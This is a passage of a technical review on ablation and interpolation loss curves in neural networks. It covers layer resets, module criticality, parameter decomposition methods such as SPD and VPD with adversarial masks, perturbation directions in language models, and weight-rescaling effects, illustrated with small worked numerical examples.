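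Most of these networks had no batch normalization. When Zhang and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 that had it, many layers did worse when reset to the weights they had after one epoch than when reset to their initial weights. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) reports similar results for speech-recognition models, with more ambient layers in larger models.

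### Module criticality

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, measured the points between the two ends and also tested how much noise the layer tolerates there. They place the initial weights at α = 0 and the trained weights at α = 1. A module is a single convolutional or fully connected layer, and the criticality of module i is

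μᵢ = min α²‖θᵢᶠ − θᵢ⁰‖² / σ², subject to E[error(θᵢ(α) + u)] ≤ ε

The minimum is over all α and σ between 0 and 1. The terms are:

- θᵢ⁰ and θᵢᶠ are the module's initial and trained weights, so α‖θᵢᶠ − θᵢ⁰‖ is its distance from the initial weights at point α.
- u is random noise with standard deviation σ, added to every weight of the module. E averages over this noise.
- The error is the share of training examples the network gets wrong while all other modules stay trained. The threshold ε was 0.1 when they compared networks.

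Criticality is low if the module can be moved most of the way back to its initial weights and still tolerate a lot of noise. Suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10 in training. If one stays within the threshold at α = 0.1 with σ = 0.1, its criticality is at most (1/0.1)² = 100. If the best values for the other are α = 0.8 and σ = 0.05, its criticality is (8/0.05)² = 25,600. A module that tolerates a complete reset (α = 0) plus a little noise has a criticality of zero.

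The constraint applies only at the chosen α. A module whose error rose above ε partway along the line and then fell again could still get a low score. Chatterji and colleagues saw no such rise in their curves for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training loss, training error and test error all worsened steadily from the trained weights to the initial ones, both for a critical module (the second convolution in the first block of stage 2) and for a non-critical one. Resetting most other modules had little effect, and the pattern was similar with a different initialization and with Adam.

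They score a network by adding up the criticalities of all its modules, and use the score to predict the gap between training and test error. Across nine architectures on CIFAR-10, ranking by this score ordered 28 of the 36 pairs correctly, more than any of the six other measures they tried. The theoretical bound behind the score requires values of α and σ that work for all modules at once. But the sum uses values found for each module while the others are intact, and the network may not work well with all those changes together.

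### Curves for blocks of a ResNet

Vlaar and Frankle moved whole convolutional blocks of a ResNet-18 between their initial weights (α = 0) and trained weights (α = 1). When they moved the entire network, the loss stayed flat until close to the trained weights. The loss fell steadily for some blocks, but for blocks 2 and 3 and the first half of block 4, it rose before it fell.

These rises don't necessarily contradict the steady curves in the criticality study, because Chatterji and colleagues moved single convolutions rather than whole blocks. A block also contains batch normalization, so some of the rises may come from running averages that don't fit the mixed weights.

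Vlaar and Frankle then retrained the network with a smaller initial learning rate in the blocks whose loss had risen. The loss no longer rose, but the network became less accurate. They did the same with VGG-11, where the loss had risen for layers 4 to 10. The table gives test accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Initial learning rate | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 everywhere | 92.2% | 91.9% |
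| 0.01 only where the loss had risen | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| 0.01 only where it had fallen steadily | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| 0.01 everywhere | 90.3% | 90.9% |

A rise in loss is therefore not a sign that training went badly in a block. The experiment shows that the blocks with rises were the ones that needed the large learning rate, but it doesn't prove that rises improve accuracy, because a smaller learning rate also changes much else about a block's final weights. The blocks with rises also needed weight decay. When Vlaar and Frankle removed it from only those blocks of ResNet-18, accuracy fell to 90.1%, compared with 91.5% when they removed it from only the other blocks.

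The block curves were also sensitive to changes that hardly affected the whole-network curve. Training without random flips and crops of the images lowered the rises, while deeper ResNets generally had higher ones. In VGG-11, halving the width of all the layers without rises reduced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while narrowing the layers with rises reduced it by 0.8. ResNet-18 did not show the same pattern, so Vlaar and Frankle advise caution about using the curves to decide which layers can be smaller.

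### Averaging one layer of two trained networks

The reset value can also come from another trained network. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, took two trained networks and replaced only one layer of the first with the average of that layer's weights in both networks. They compared the loss at this midpoint with the mean loss of the two original networks.

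They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks without batch normalization on CIFAR-10. The networks in each pair differed in their initial weights, the order of the data or the data itself. In every case, averaging the whole networks produced a barrier, but averaging any single layer produced at most a negligible one. They call this property layer-wise linear mode connectivity.

Next they averaged a growing group of layers, adding one at a time from either the input or the output end. The barrier appeared when the group reached the middle layers. They could average many layers without a barrier if they took them only from the two ends. VGG-11 behaved similarly. But when the networks were trained from different initial weights with a low learning rate, the layers near the input also caused barriers.

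The loss can show no increase at the midpoint but still rise further along the line. When Adilova and colleagues replaced a layer completely with the other network's version, the loss rose for some layers of ResNet-18, the same layers that Zhang and colleagues had found critical.

Adilova and colleagues prove that, for a linear network with squared error, the loss is convex along any line that changes only one layer, so it never rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends. But the network at the far end is a hybrid, with one layer from the second network and the rest from the first. Its loss can be high even if both original networks have zero loss, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a low loss at the midpoint.

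An example is the earlier line between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), two zero-loss settings of the network with loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)². With (2, 0.5) at α = 0, moving one or both weights towards their values in (0.5, 2) gives:

| Weights moved | Loss at α = 0.5 | Loss at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ only | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| w₂ only | 1.13 | 4.5 |
| both | 0.16 | 0 |

Moving w₂ alone does more damage than moving both, because the fall in w₁ compensates for the rise in w₂. In the ResNets, moving many layers did more damage than moving any one of them. Single-layer curves can therefore overstate or understate the effect of moving layers together.

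### Layers in language models

Single layers of transformers mostly average well too. Adilova and colleagues found few layer-wise barriers between small GPT-like models with 12 layers. The main exception was the last layer. When the first and last layers shared weights, averaging the last layer produced a barrier as large as the one for the whole network. The smaller Pythia models also had clear barriers at the last layer, although their first and last layers do not share weights.

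In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) applied layer-wise lines to gemma-3-4b, a current language model with 34 layers. They first trained it further on 32 languages, which improved its predictions in those languages but reduced its reading comprehension. They then moved one group of layers between its original weights (α = 0) and its further-trained weights (α = 1), testing five values of α, while the other layers kept their further-trained weights. When they moved the middle 19 layers, comprehension accuracy fell steadily as α increased, by 7.7 percentage points in total.

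They also fully reset groups of six layers to the original weights. The table shows the change in comprehension accuracy (in percentage points) and in ChrF, a translation score out of 100. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Layers returned | Comprehension | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

Which layers matter depends on the task. The loss can also get worse when either task score improves. Returning layers 10 to 15 raised perplexity in the training languages from 7.20 to 7.55, even though comprehension improved. The last two rows share five of their six layers, yet one loses more than twice as much translation quality as the other. Either layer 27 is especially important for translation, or returning layer 33 as well recovers some of the lost quality. Only testing more combinations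 could show which explanation is right.

The same value of α can change different layers by different amounts. When *PEFT-Arena* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, later layers received much larger updates than early ones. The paper therefore scales back the updates by a different factor in each layer.

### Several layers at once

Zhang and colleagues tested whether layers that tolerate a reset alone also tolerate it together. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers, each layer above the first was individually robust, but resetting all of them at once was harmful. Resetting every other layer worked much better, so about half the layers could return to their initial weights together. The ResNets showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 was fairly robust to resetting all its ambient blocks but deeper ResNets were not.

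One possible explanation is that each trained layer can correct a small disturbance from the layer before it, but not if it has lost its own training too. If so, a flat single-layer curve means the rest of the network can compensate for that layer, which may still contribute when other layers have lost their training.

Zhang and colleagues trained a new ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 while keeping most of its blocks at their initial weights. Its error was 9.2%, compared with 8.5% for the fully trained network. Resetting the same blocks after training gave a much higher error. The joint reset therefore measures how much a particular trained network relies on the learned weights in those blocks. Training those blocks may matter far less for a network that keeps them frozen from the start.

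Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), removing the least important layer of a small language model lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference texts, by about 0.01. Removing two layers lowered the score on one type of task by 0.08 to 0.15, regardless of the criterion used to select them. Some of that drop is presumably the second layer's own effect.

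Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, reports a more dramatic case in SmolLM2-135M, which has 30 layers. He replaced each layer with the average of its two neighbours and classed nine layers as redundant because perplexity changed little. Scaling those nine together gave:

| Scale of the nine layers | Perplexity | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
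| 1 (intact) | 22.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 27.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 928 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 86,505 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 15.5 million | 13.4 |

The individual rises in cross-entropy add up to only 0.4 nats. However, averaging a layer with its neighbours is a different ablation from scaling it to zero, and the test set had just ten sentences. The nine layers include the first and the last, which have only one neighbour each and a reported change of exactly zero. This suggests that they were never replaced. Adding noise to the last layer raised perplexity to 1,289, so some of the collapse may come from a layer that was important on its own.

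If each of D layers is either trained or reset, there are 2^D possible networks. The single-layer curves start at the intact network and reach only D of the others. With 30 layers, they reach 30 of more than a billion. Testing every pair would take another 435 ablations and still miss interactions among three or more layers.

A particular joint ablation can be measured without any of this, along its own interpolation line, where all the chosen layers move together. Each point on the line takes one run of the network, as it does for a single layer. Subtracting the single-layer rises in loss from the joint rise at the same α gives the interaction. In the two-weight example, it is −1.04 at α = 0.5 and −4.78 at α = 1.

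## Partial ablation as a test of weight components

Layers are convenient parts to ablate, but the weights behind one piece of behaviour may lie in several layers, next to weights that do something else. Parameter decomposition looks for parts that match what the network does. It writes the whole weight setting as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + ⋯ + P_C

where each P_c is a vector as long as θ. The aim is to find components such that the network needs only a few of them on any one input, and removing the others leaves its output unchanged.

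*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread across many neurons and layers, but together they form a single vector in weight space. On inputs where the network doesn't use the fact, scaling that vector to zero should change nothing. Checking this for thousands of components requires ablating many at once, and the three methods below differ mainly in which joint ablations they test.

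### Components chosen by gradient attribution

Braun and colleagues published Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. One part of its training makes the components sum to the original weights, and another penalizes components that spread over more layers or dimensions than necessary. The remaining part tries to make a few components sufficient for each input, in two steps:

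1. Run the original network, compute the gradients of its outputs, and use them to estimate how much each component contributes. This estimate is the component's attribution.
2. Add up only the components with the largest attributions, run the network with that sum as its weights, and train the components to bring its output closer to the original one.

An attribution is a first-order Taylor estimate applied to the outputs instead of the loss. Braun and colleagues used an estimate because components, like layers, can be ablated in too many combinations to test them all.

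APD found the expected components in three toy models. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), and argued that gradient attributions often approximate a component's causal effect poorly. First-order estimates fail here for the same reasons as in pruning, but the errors also affect training, because a wrong attribution can select the wrong component, which is then trained to reproduce the output. APD's results also depended heavily on how many components it selected, and nobody would know the right number in advance for a realistic network.

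### Causal importance

SPD replaces attributions with actual ablations. It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the layer's input, v_c, and writes to one direction in its output, u_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. Subcomponents take far less memory than APD's components, each of which is as large as the whole network.

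For every input, small auxiliary networks predict a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent. A subcomponent with g_c = 1 has to stay at full strength, and one with g_c = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1 without affecting the output. If g_c = 0.95, it can lose up to 5% of its strength. Its strength in a particular test, which the method calls its mask, is

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c, for r_c between 0 and 1.

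At r_c = 1 the subcomponent is intact, and at r_c = 0 its strength is g_c. SPD requires the output to stay approximately the same for every choice of the r values. Setting every g_c to 1 would trivially satisfy this requirement, so training also penalizes large causal importances.

### The straight line as the diagonal of a cube

If n subcomponents have causal importances below 1, their r values are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional cube. The network is intact at the corner where every r is 1. At the opposite corner, every r is 0 and all n subcomponents are as weak as their causal importances allow.

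Now give every subcomponent the same value, r_c = 1 − α. If P_c is subcomponent c written as a vector over all the weights, the weight setting becomes

Σ [1 − α(1 − g_c)]P_c = (1 − α) Σ P_c + α Σ g_cP_c

This is the interpolation line from the intact weights at α = 0 to the ablated weights at α = 1, and it runs along the main diagonal of the cube.

Bushnaq and colleagues state their requirement in terms of monotonic ablation curves, which are paths from the intact corner to the ablated corner along which no subcomponent regains strength. One such path is the diagonal, and another follows the edges of the cube, removing one subcomponent at a time. The requirement covers the entire cube because such a path can go straight from the intact corner to any point in the cube and then straight to the ablated corner.

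The earlier two-weight network shows what the diagonal can miss. Let the correct output be 0, so the loss is ½(w₁w₂)², and let the trained weights be w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Suppose a decomposition has three components, where A supplies w₁, B contributes −1 to w₂, and the third contributes +1 to w₂. Suppose also that the decomposition classifies only the third as important. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the weights are w₁ = a and w₂ = 1 − b.

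| Strength of A | Strength of B | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The top three rows lie on the interpolation line, where the loss barely rises and the ablation effect is zero. Removing B alone raises the loss to 0.5, so the claim is false and B has to count as important too. When B is at full strength, w₂ stays at zero and A can have any strength.

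SPD's lines also differ from those in earlier sections because causal importances depend on the input, so each input has its own ablated corner. In a language model, each position in the text also has its own, so a single run can use different weights at different positions.

### Results on toy models

SPD can't test every point of the cube, so at each training step it draws each r_c uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and penalizes any difference between the masked and original outputs. One draw per step was enough. A second penalty does the same but masks only one layer at a time.

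Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks built for simple tasks. One network squeezes five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them, and its weight matrix has one column per feature. Given 20 subcomponents, SPD matched five of them to the columns and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. The directions matched to three decimal places, and the lengths averaged 99.3% of the true ones, while APD's components were about 10% too short. When the researchers inserted a two-by-two identity matrix into the middle of the network, SPD found the expected seven subcomponents, but APD failed.

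Another network computes 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. In the matrix leading into the neurons, SPD found one subcomponent per function. In the matrix leading out of them, it found 50 subcomponents that appeared to work together as a single component. APD had split that matrix into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's decomposition is correct, but they had not known which decomposition to expect, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

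SPD also handled versions of the task with neurons spread over two and three layers, although the results varied with the random seed. APD had struggled with more than two layers.

### Random masks and the middle of the cube

Random masks cover a cube with few dimensions reasonably well. In the example with A and B, random strengths give an average loss of 0.056, which is enough to show that the claim is false. In a cube with thousands of dimensions, random masks test very little.

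A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/√12, or about 0.289. The average of n independent such numbers has standard deviation 0.289/√n, which is about 0.003 for n = 10,000. An average below 0.45 would be more than 17 standard deviations below the mean. Nearly every random mask therefore removes about half of the total, and training hardly ever samples a network with almost everything ablated.

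This matters when most of the increase in loss comes near full ablation. Take the earlier saturated model, whose margin of 6 gives a loss of 0.002, and suppose that 10,000 components supply equal shares of the margin and that a bad decomposition labels them all unimportant. Random masks leave a margin of 3 ± 0.02 and a loss of about 0.05, while removing all the components raises the loss to 0.69.

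Random masks can also miss contributions that cancel. Suppose 5,000 components each add 0.001 to an output score and another 5,000 subtract 0.001 each. The changes cancel at every α along the straight line, and random masks typically shift the score by only 0.03. Removing only the components that add to the score lowers it by 5.

### Adversarial masks

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) in April 2026. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the random masks and add a second optimizer that searches for the most damaging masks. This optimizer computes the gradient of the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs with respect to the r values. It then moves the r values in the direction that increases the divergence and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. Training gives the random and adversarial penalties equal weight.

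Searching from scratch at every training step would take too much computation, so VPD keeps its r values from one batch to the next and improves them with three updates per step. For evaluation, it restarts the search on each batch and makes more updates, in case the saved values got stuck at a poor solution during training.

The evaluation also uses one set of r values for all the inputs in a batch. Without this restriction, the test would reject decompositions that Bushnaq and colleagues consider valid. A network can fit more circuits than it has neurons if the circuits share neurons. The circuits that an input doesn't use then add small random contributions to the computation, which normally cancel, as in the example with 10,000 components. If the optimizer could choose r values separately for each input, it could remove only the contributions with one sign and make the sum large. The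 signs differ between inputs, so the optimizer can't do this as easily with a shared set of r values.

### Results on a language model

VPD split 24 weight matrices of the 67-million-weight model into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these had a causal importance above zero at each position in the text, and the rest give a cube with almost 9,800 dimensions.

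The table gives cross-entropy on held-out text. The original model scored 2.71.

| Subcomponent strengths | r | Cross-entropy (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at full strength | 1 | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Equal to their causal importances | 0 | 2.99 | 9% |

The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss. The measurements leave out the small remainder that must be added to the subcomponents to make them sum exactly to the original weights. The first and last rows are the two ends of the diagonal, so the ablation effect is 0.27 nats. Judged by the last column, this is a large drop in performance from ablating subcomponents that are supposed to be unimportant. The middle row isn't on the diagonal, because the r values differ between subcomponents.

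Adversarial masks did much more damage. The divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 nats after 20 updates of the r values, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens gives a divergence of at most 10.8. Ablating only unimportant subcomponents can therefore make the model worse than guessing, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

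They also trained a decomposition with only random masks, leaving the other settings unchanged. Adding adversarial masks improved cross-entropy most at small values of r, near complete ablation, where random masks provide almost no training. Without adversarial training, the optimizer could find masks that made the outputs worse than random. It could also find such masks for the full method, at least after 160 updates, so adversarial training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

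This comparison comes closest to a loss curve. If every subcomponent has the same r in each measurement, the losses trace the diagonal of the cube. Otherwise, the three methods compare the outputs of the altered and original networks during training and do not plot the loss along lines. An experimenter could easily add such a curve by taking the causal importances from a finished decomposition and setting every r to 1 − α. A rise in loss would count against the decomposition, but a flat curve would rule out a rise only along the diagonal.

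A set of subcomponents can pass a test of complete ablation but fail one of partial ablation. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, and found that 14 were enough when they reduced the rest to their causal importances. When they let the optimizer choose strengths for the rest, the prediction failed completely. A search that used adversarial masks from the start kept 162 subcomponents for a similar prediction, the closing bracket after "< u". The announcement, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, says that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which subcomponents in such sets affect the output.

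Decompositions that pass the tests equally well can have different components. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with five random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its nearest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents but well below 1. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

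### Interactions between components

A real network contains nonlinear units, so the KL divergence can be largest at intermediate strengths, inside the cube. If the model's output scores changed linearly with each subcomponent's strength while the others stayed fixed, the largest value would lie at a corner, because the KL divergence is a convex function of the scores and would then be convex in each strength separately. Testing every combination of full strength and maximum ablation would then be enough.

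The effect of ablating one subcomponent also depends on which others are ablated. In the bracket example, removing one of two important subcomponents lowered the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Cross-entropy rose by 1.24 and 0.81 nats for the separate removals and by 2.48 nats for the joint removal, so the interaction adds 0.42 nats.

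An appendix to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* looks for such interactions at the model's neurons. Many subcomponents feed the same neuron, which applies a curved function to their sum, so the effect of one can depend on the others. The appendix measures how strongly subcomponent d could interfere with subcomponent c by multiplying two ratios:

(Σᵢ |U_ic||U_id| / Σᵢ U_ic²) × (Σₜ |A_cₜ||A_dₜ| / Σₜ A_cₜ²)

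U_ic is the weight from c to neuron i, and A_cₜ is the activation of c at position t, weighted by causal importance. The measure is 1 when c and d are the same. If c and d feed the same neurons and have the same activations, but c's weights are twice as large, then d's influence on c is 0.5 and c's influence on d is 2.

In the model's first layer, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores came from subcomponents in the same larger component, or from a few that interacted with almost all the others. This fits the expectation that training keeps unrelated circuits from interacting, since they would otherwise corrupt each other's results. The second layer had many more interactions, possibly because the decomposition is flawed there. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude. It shows where subcomponents interact but not how much the interaction changes the output, so it can't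 predict which ablation lines will depart from a parabola.

### How artificial are partly ablated networks?

Nobody trains or uses a language model with 10,000 of its subcomponents set to arbitrary strengths, so one could object that such a model's failure reveals little about how the intact model works.

Bushnaq and colleagues answer with a decomposition that passes a weaker test, in which all the unimportant components are removed completely. For each training input, it has a component that produces the right output on its own and is labelled important only for that input. One more component, never labelled important, makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output under the weaker test, but it is only a lookup table, and one could build it without examining the network's weights. It fails when some of the unimportant components stay in place,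 because they interfere with the important one.

Robustness also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output for one input and a second set explains it for another, a network containing both sets should still produce both outputs. Otherwise, explanations of single inputs can't be combined to explain the whole network.

These arguments are convincing for combinations of complete removals, which lie at the corners of the cube, but they give less support to tests at half strength. The reason for those tests is the definition of causal importance. Intermediate strengths also give the adversarial optimizer a continuous space to search.

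A comparison with transcoders supports testing under varied conditions. Transcoders are separately trained approximations that stand in for parts of a network. The best ones raised cross-entropy by only 0.18 nats when they received inputs from the intact network, as in their training. Transcoders trained this way raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when earlier replacements had already distorted their inputs. VPD did worse than the best transcoders on intact inputs, but its rise stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 nats in both conditions and when the experimenters replaced one layer at a time.

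How much robustness to require is still an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest considering which ablations people would perform. Someone might remove the components behind a model's knowledge of biology, for example, and expect its behaviour on other subjects to stay the same. A decomposition could be robust enough for that use even if a long search would find damaging masks.

The current test may also be stricter than necessary because VPD groups subcomponents into larger components only after training. If two subcomponents belong to one component, an experimenter would scale them by the same amount, moving along the diagonal of the square of possible scalings. The adversarial optimizer searches the whole square, so it can penalize the decomposition for combinations that no ablation of the full component would produce.

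## How the curve depends on direction, scale and data

The search for damaging masks changed only the strengths of components that a decomposition had already found. The weights can change in many other directions, and the loss may stay flat along one and rise sharply along another. The curve also depends on how the network's weights are scaled, which data the experimenter uses and which values replace the ablated weights.

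### Random and worst-case directions in language models

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares random directions with directions chosen to do as much harm as possible. It tests instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with 7 or 8 billion weights each, on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests.

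They put the intact model at α = 0 and added α times a vector of random numbers with standard deviation 1, so α is the typical change in each weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, the knowledge and mathematics scores stayed at 0.76 and 0.84 up to α = 0.0015, and the safety score stayed at 1 up to α = 0.001. The programming score fell slowly and then collapsed:

| α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
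|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

These moves are long. At α = 0.003 the displacement has a length of about 251, compared with a distance of 152 between the model and its official long-context version.

Chen and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the worst-case direction, meaning the vector of the same length that raised the loss most. Every model lost all four capabilities at the smallest distance they plotted, so the plots don't show where the collapse begins. The optimizer may also have missed worse directions.

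Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took the displacement from Qwen2.5-7B to its long-context version and rescaled it to the length of a random vector. The resulting curve resembled the one for a random direction. The direction from fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, had a narrower safe range.

The flat stretches in the curve are partly due to the choice of measure, since a benchmark score such as accuracy can stay constant while the loss rises. The curve for Qwen2.5-7B was smooth on a benchmark based on the probabilities the model assigns to given answers.

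Chen and colleagues plotted one random direction per model because different random directions gave nearly identical curves. To justify generalizing from a sample, they treat each direction as a trial that passes if the score doesn't drop within a chosen distance. If x of n directions pass, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower limit on the share p of all directions that would pass. With 99% confidence, this limit is the p at which x or more passes would have a probability of 0.5%. If all n pass, the limit solves

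pⁿ = 0.005

which gives 59% for 10 directions, 95% for 100 and 99.5% for 1,000. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so the argument works in billions of dimensions.

With a sample size of 100,000, the paper concludes that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged. It states this result for α = 0.01 but describes a test that went only up to 0.003, so it is unclear how far the result extends. The argument also doesn't cover the directions that do change the score. The worst-case direction and the directions of most ablations can belong to a share far too small for any sample to find.

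### A random direction as a control

A large ablation might raise the loss just because it moves the weights a long way. To check this, an experimenter can move the intact network the same distance in several random directions, as Kiss and colleagues did for lines between trained networks. If the random moves raise the loss as much as the ablation does, the rise is no evidence that the ablated part had a special role. If they raise it much less, distance alone doesn't explain the ablation's effect.

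But a harmless random direction doesn't show that an ablation is harmless. If the loss follows a parabola with zero slope at the intact weights, a random displacement of length ‖δ‖ in a network with d weights raises it on average by

½‖δ‖² × (sum of the eigenvalues of H)/d

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* that the curvature in a plot along random directions is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A few sharply curved directions hardly affect this average. Suppose that in a network with 67 million weights the curvature is 10 in 100 perpendicular directions and zero in all the others. A move of length 1 along one of those 100 directions raises the loss by 5. A move of the same length in a random direction raises it by 0.0000075 on average.

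Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to the weight change made by any particular ablation. Li and colleagues give √(2/(πd)) as the approximate expected absolute cosine similarity between two random vectors with d entries, which is about 0.0001 for 67 million weights. They found that random directions captured almost none of a network's movement during training, even though two dimensions captured 40% to 90% of the variation in the training paths.

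In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the loss depended strongly on the direction in which the weights moved. They trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, which had a cross-entropy of 3.05 on web text. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised it to 3.13. Fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text, raised it to 4.90, though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far. Chen and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning should do less harm than random noise, but this comparison doesn't support that claim for moves of equal length.

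An ablation that zeroes one layer also changes only that layer, whereas a random displacement of the same length over the whole network is spread across every layer. Zeroing a group of weights lowers the squared norm of all the weights, ‖θ‖², by ‖δ‖², while a random displacement usually raises it by about the same amount. A closer control changes only the weights that the ablation changes, by the same total distance.

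### Rescaling the weights

Distance is a doubtful measure because very different weight settings can compute the same function. A ReLU unit satisfies ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) calls this a neuron-wise reparameterization.

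If the experimenter rescales both ends of an interpolation line in the same way, the loss curve doesn't change. To prove this, let S be a linear map on weight settings that never changes the loss, so L(Sθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Rescaling one unit by a fixed c is such a map, and so is reordering the neurons. The point at α on the line from Sθ_A to Sθ_B is

(1 − α)Sθ_A + αSθ_B = S[(1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B] = Sθ(α)

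where the first step uses only the linearity of S. The loss at this point is L(Sθ(α)) = L(θ(α)), which is the loss at the same α on the original line. The slope and directional curvature at α = 0 therefore stay the same as well.

The proof requires the same S at both ends. Take the network y = w₂ReLU(w₁x) with x = 1, a correct output of 1 and loss ½(1 − y)². The intact setting (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) is at α = 0, and the ablated setting (1, 0) is at α = 1. Rescaling by c = 4 turns them into (4, 0.25) and (4, 0), which compute the same functions as the original settings.

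| α | Neither or both ends rescaled | Only the intact end | Only the ablated end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.236 | 0.031 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.397 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All the curves connect the same two functions, but in the last column the loss rises, returns to zero at α = 2/3 and then climbs to 0.5. A bump or dip on a line between two settings may therefore come from a mismatch in scale, even if the functions at its ends have not changed.

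Setting weights to zero avoids this mismatch, since zero times any c is still zero. Zeroing w₂ in the rescaled network moves it from (4, 0.25) to (4, 0), so both ends have the same scale. Resetting w₂ to an earlier value doesn't avoid the mismatch. If w₂ started at 0.5, resetting it raises the loss by 0.125 in the network (1, 1) but by 0.5 in the equivalent network (4, 0.25).

Some symmetries mix weights together, so even zeroing a single weight can have different effects in equivalent networks. Zhao and colleagues point out that attention layers multiply their query and key matrices directly, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them doesn't change the product. For example, a query (1, 0) and a key (1, 0) give an attention score of 1, the sum of the products of their entries. Rotating both by 45° turns each into about (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the score at 1. Zeroing the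 query's first entry lowers the score to 0 in the original network but only to 0.5 in the rotated one.

Random directions of fixed length have a similar problem. In the two-weight network, a random move of length 0.1 from (1, 1) raises the loss by 0.005 on average. From (10, 0.1), which computes the same function, the average rise is 0.25. A change of 0.1 barely affects a weight of 10, but it can double a weight of 0.1 or reduce it to zero. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues prove in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has equivalent settings with arbitrarily large maximum curvature.

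Such extreme settings may be rare in practice. In an experiment in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), rescaling a network's weights during training made its measured sharpness jump, but further training quickly lowered it again. Li and colleagues found that ordinary training choices can still change the scale of the weights enough to mislead. They trained two VGG-9 networks on CIFAR-10, one with batches of 128 images and one with batches of 8,192, and measured the loss on the line from the first (α = 0) to the second (α = 1). The small-batch network appeared to lie in a wide valley and the large-batch network in a narrow one. When they added weight decay, the valley widths appeared to swap, although the small-batch network did better on new images in both cases.

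Li and colleagues attributed the apparent widths to the size of the weights. Training with small batches makes more updates per epoch, so weight decay shrinks the weights more. These networks used batch normalization, so the size of the weights did not affect the output. But a step of a given length is still a larger relative change when the weights are small.

### Filter normalization

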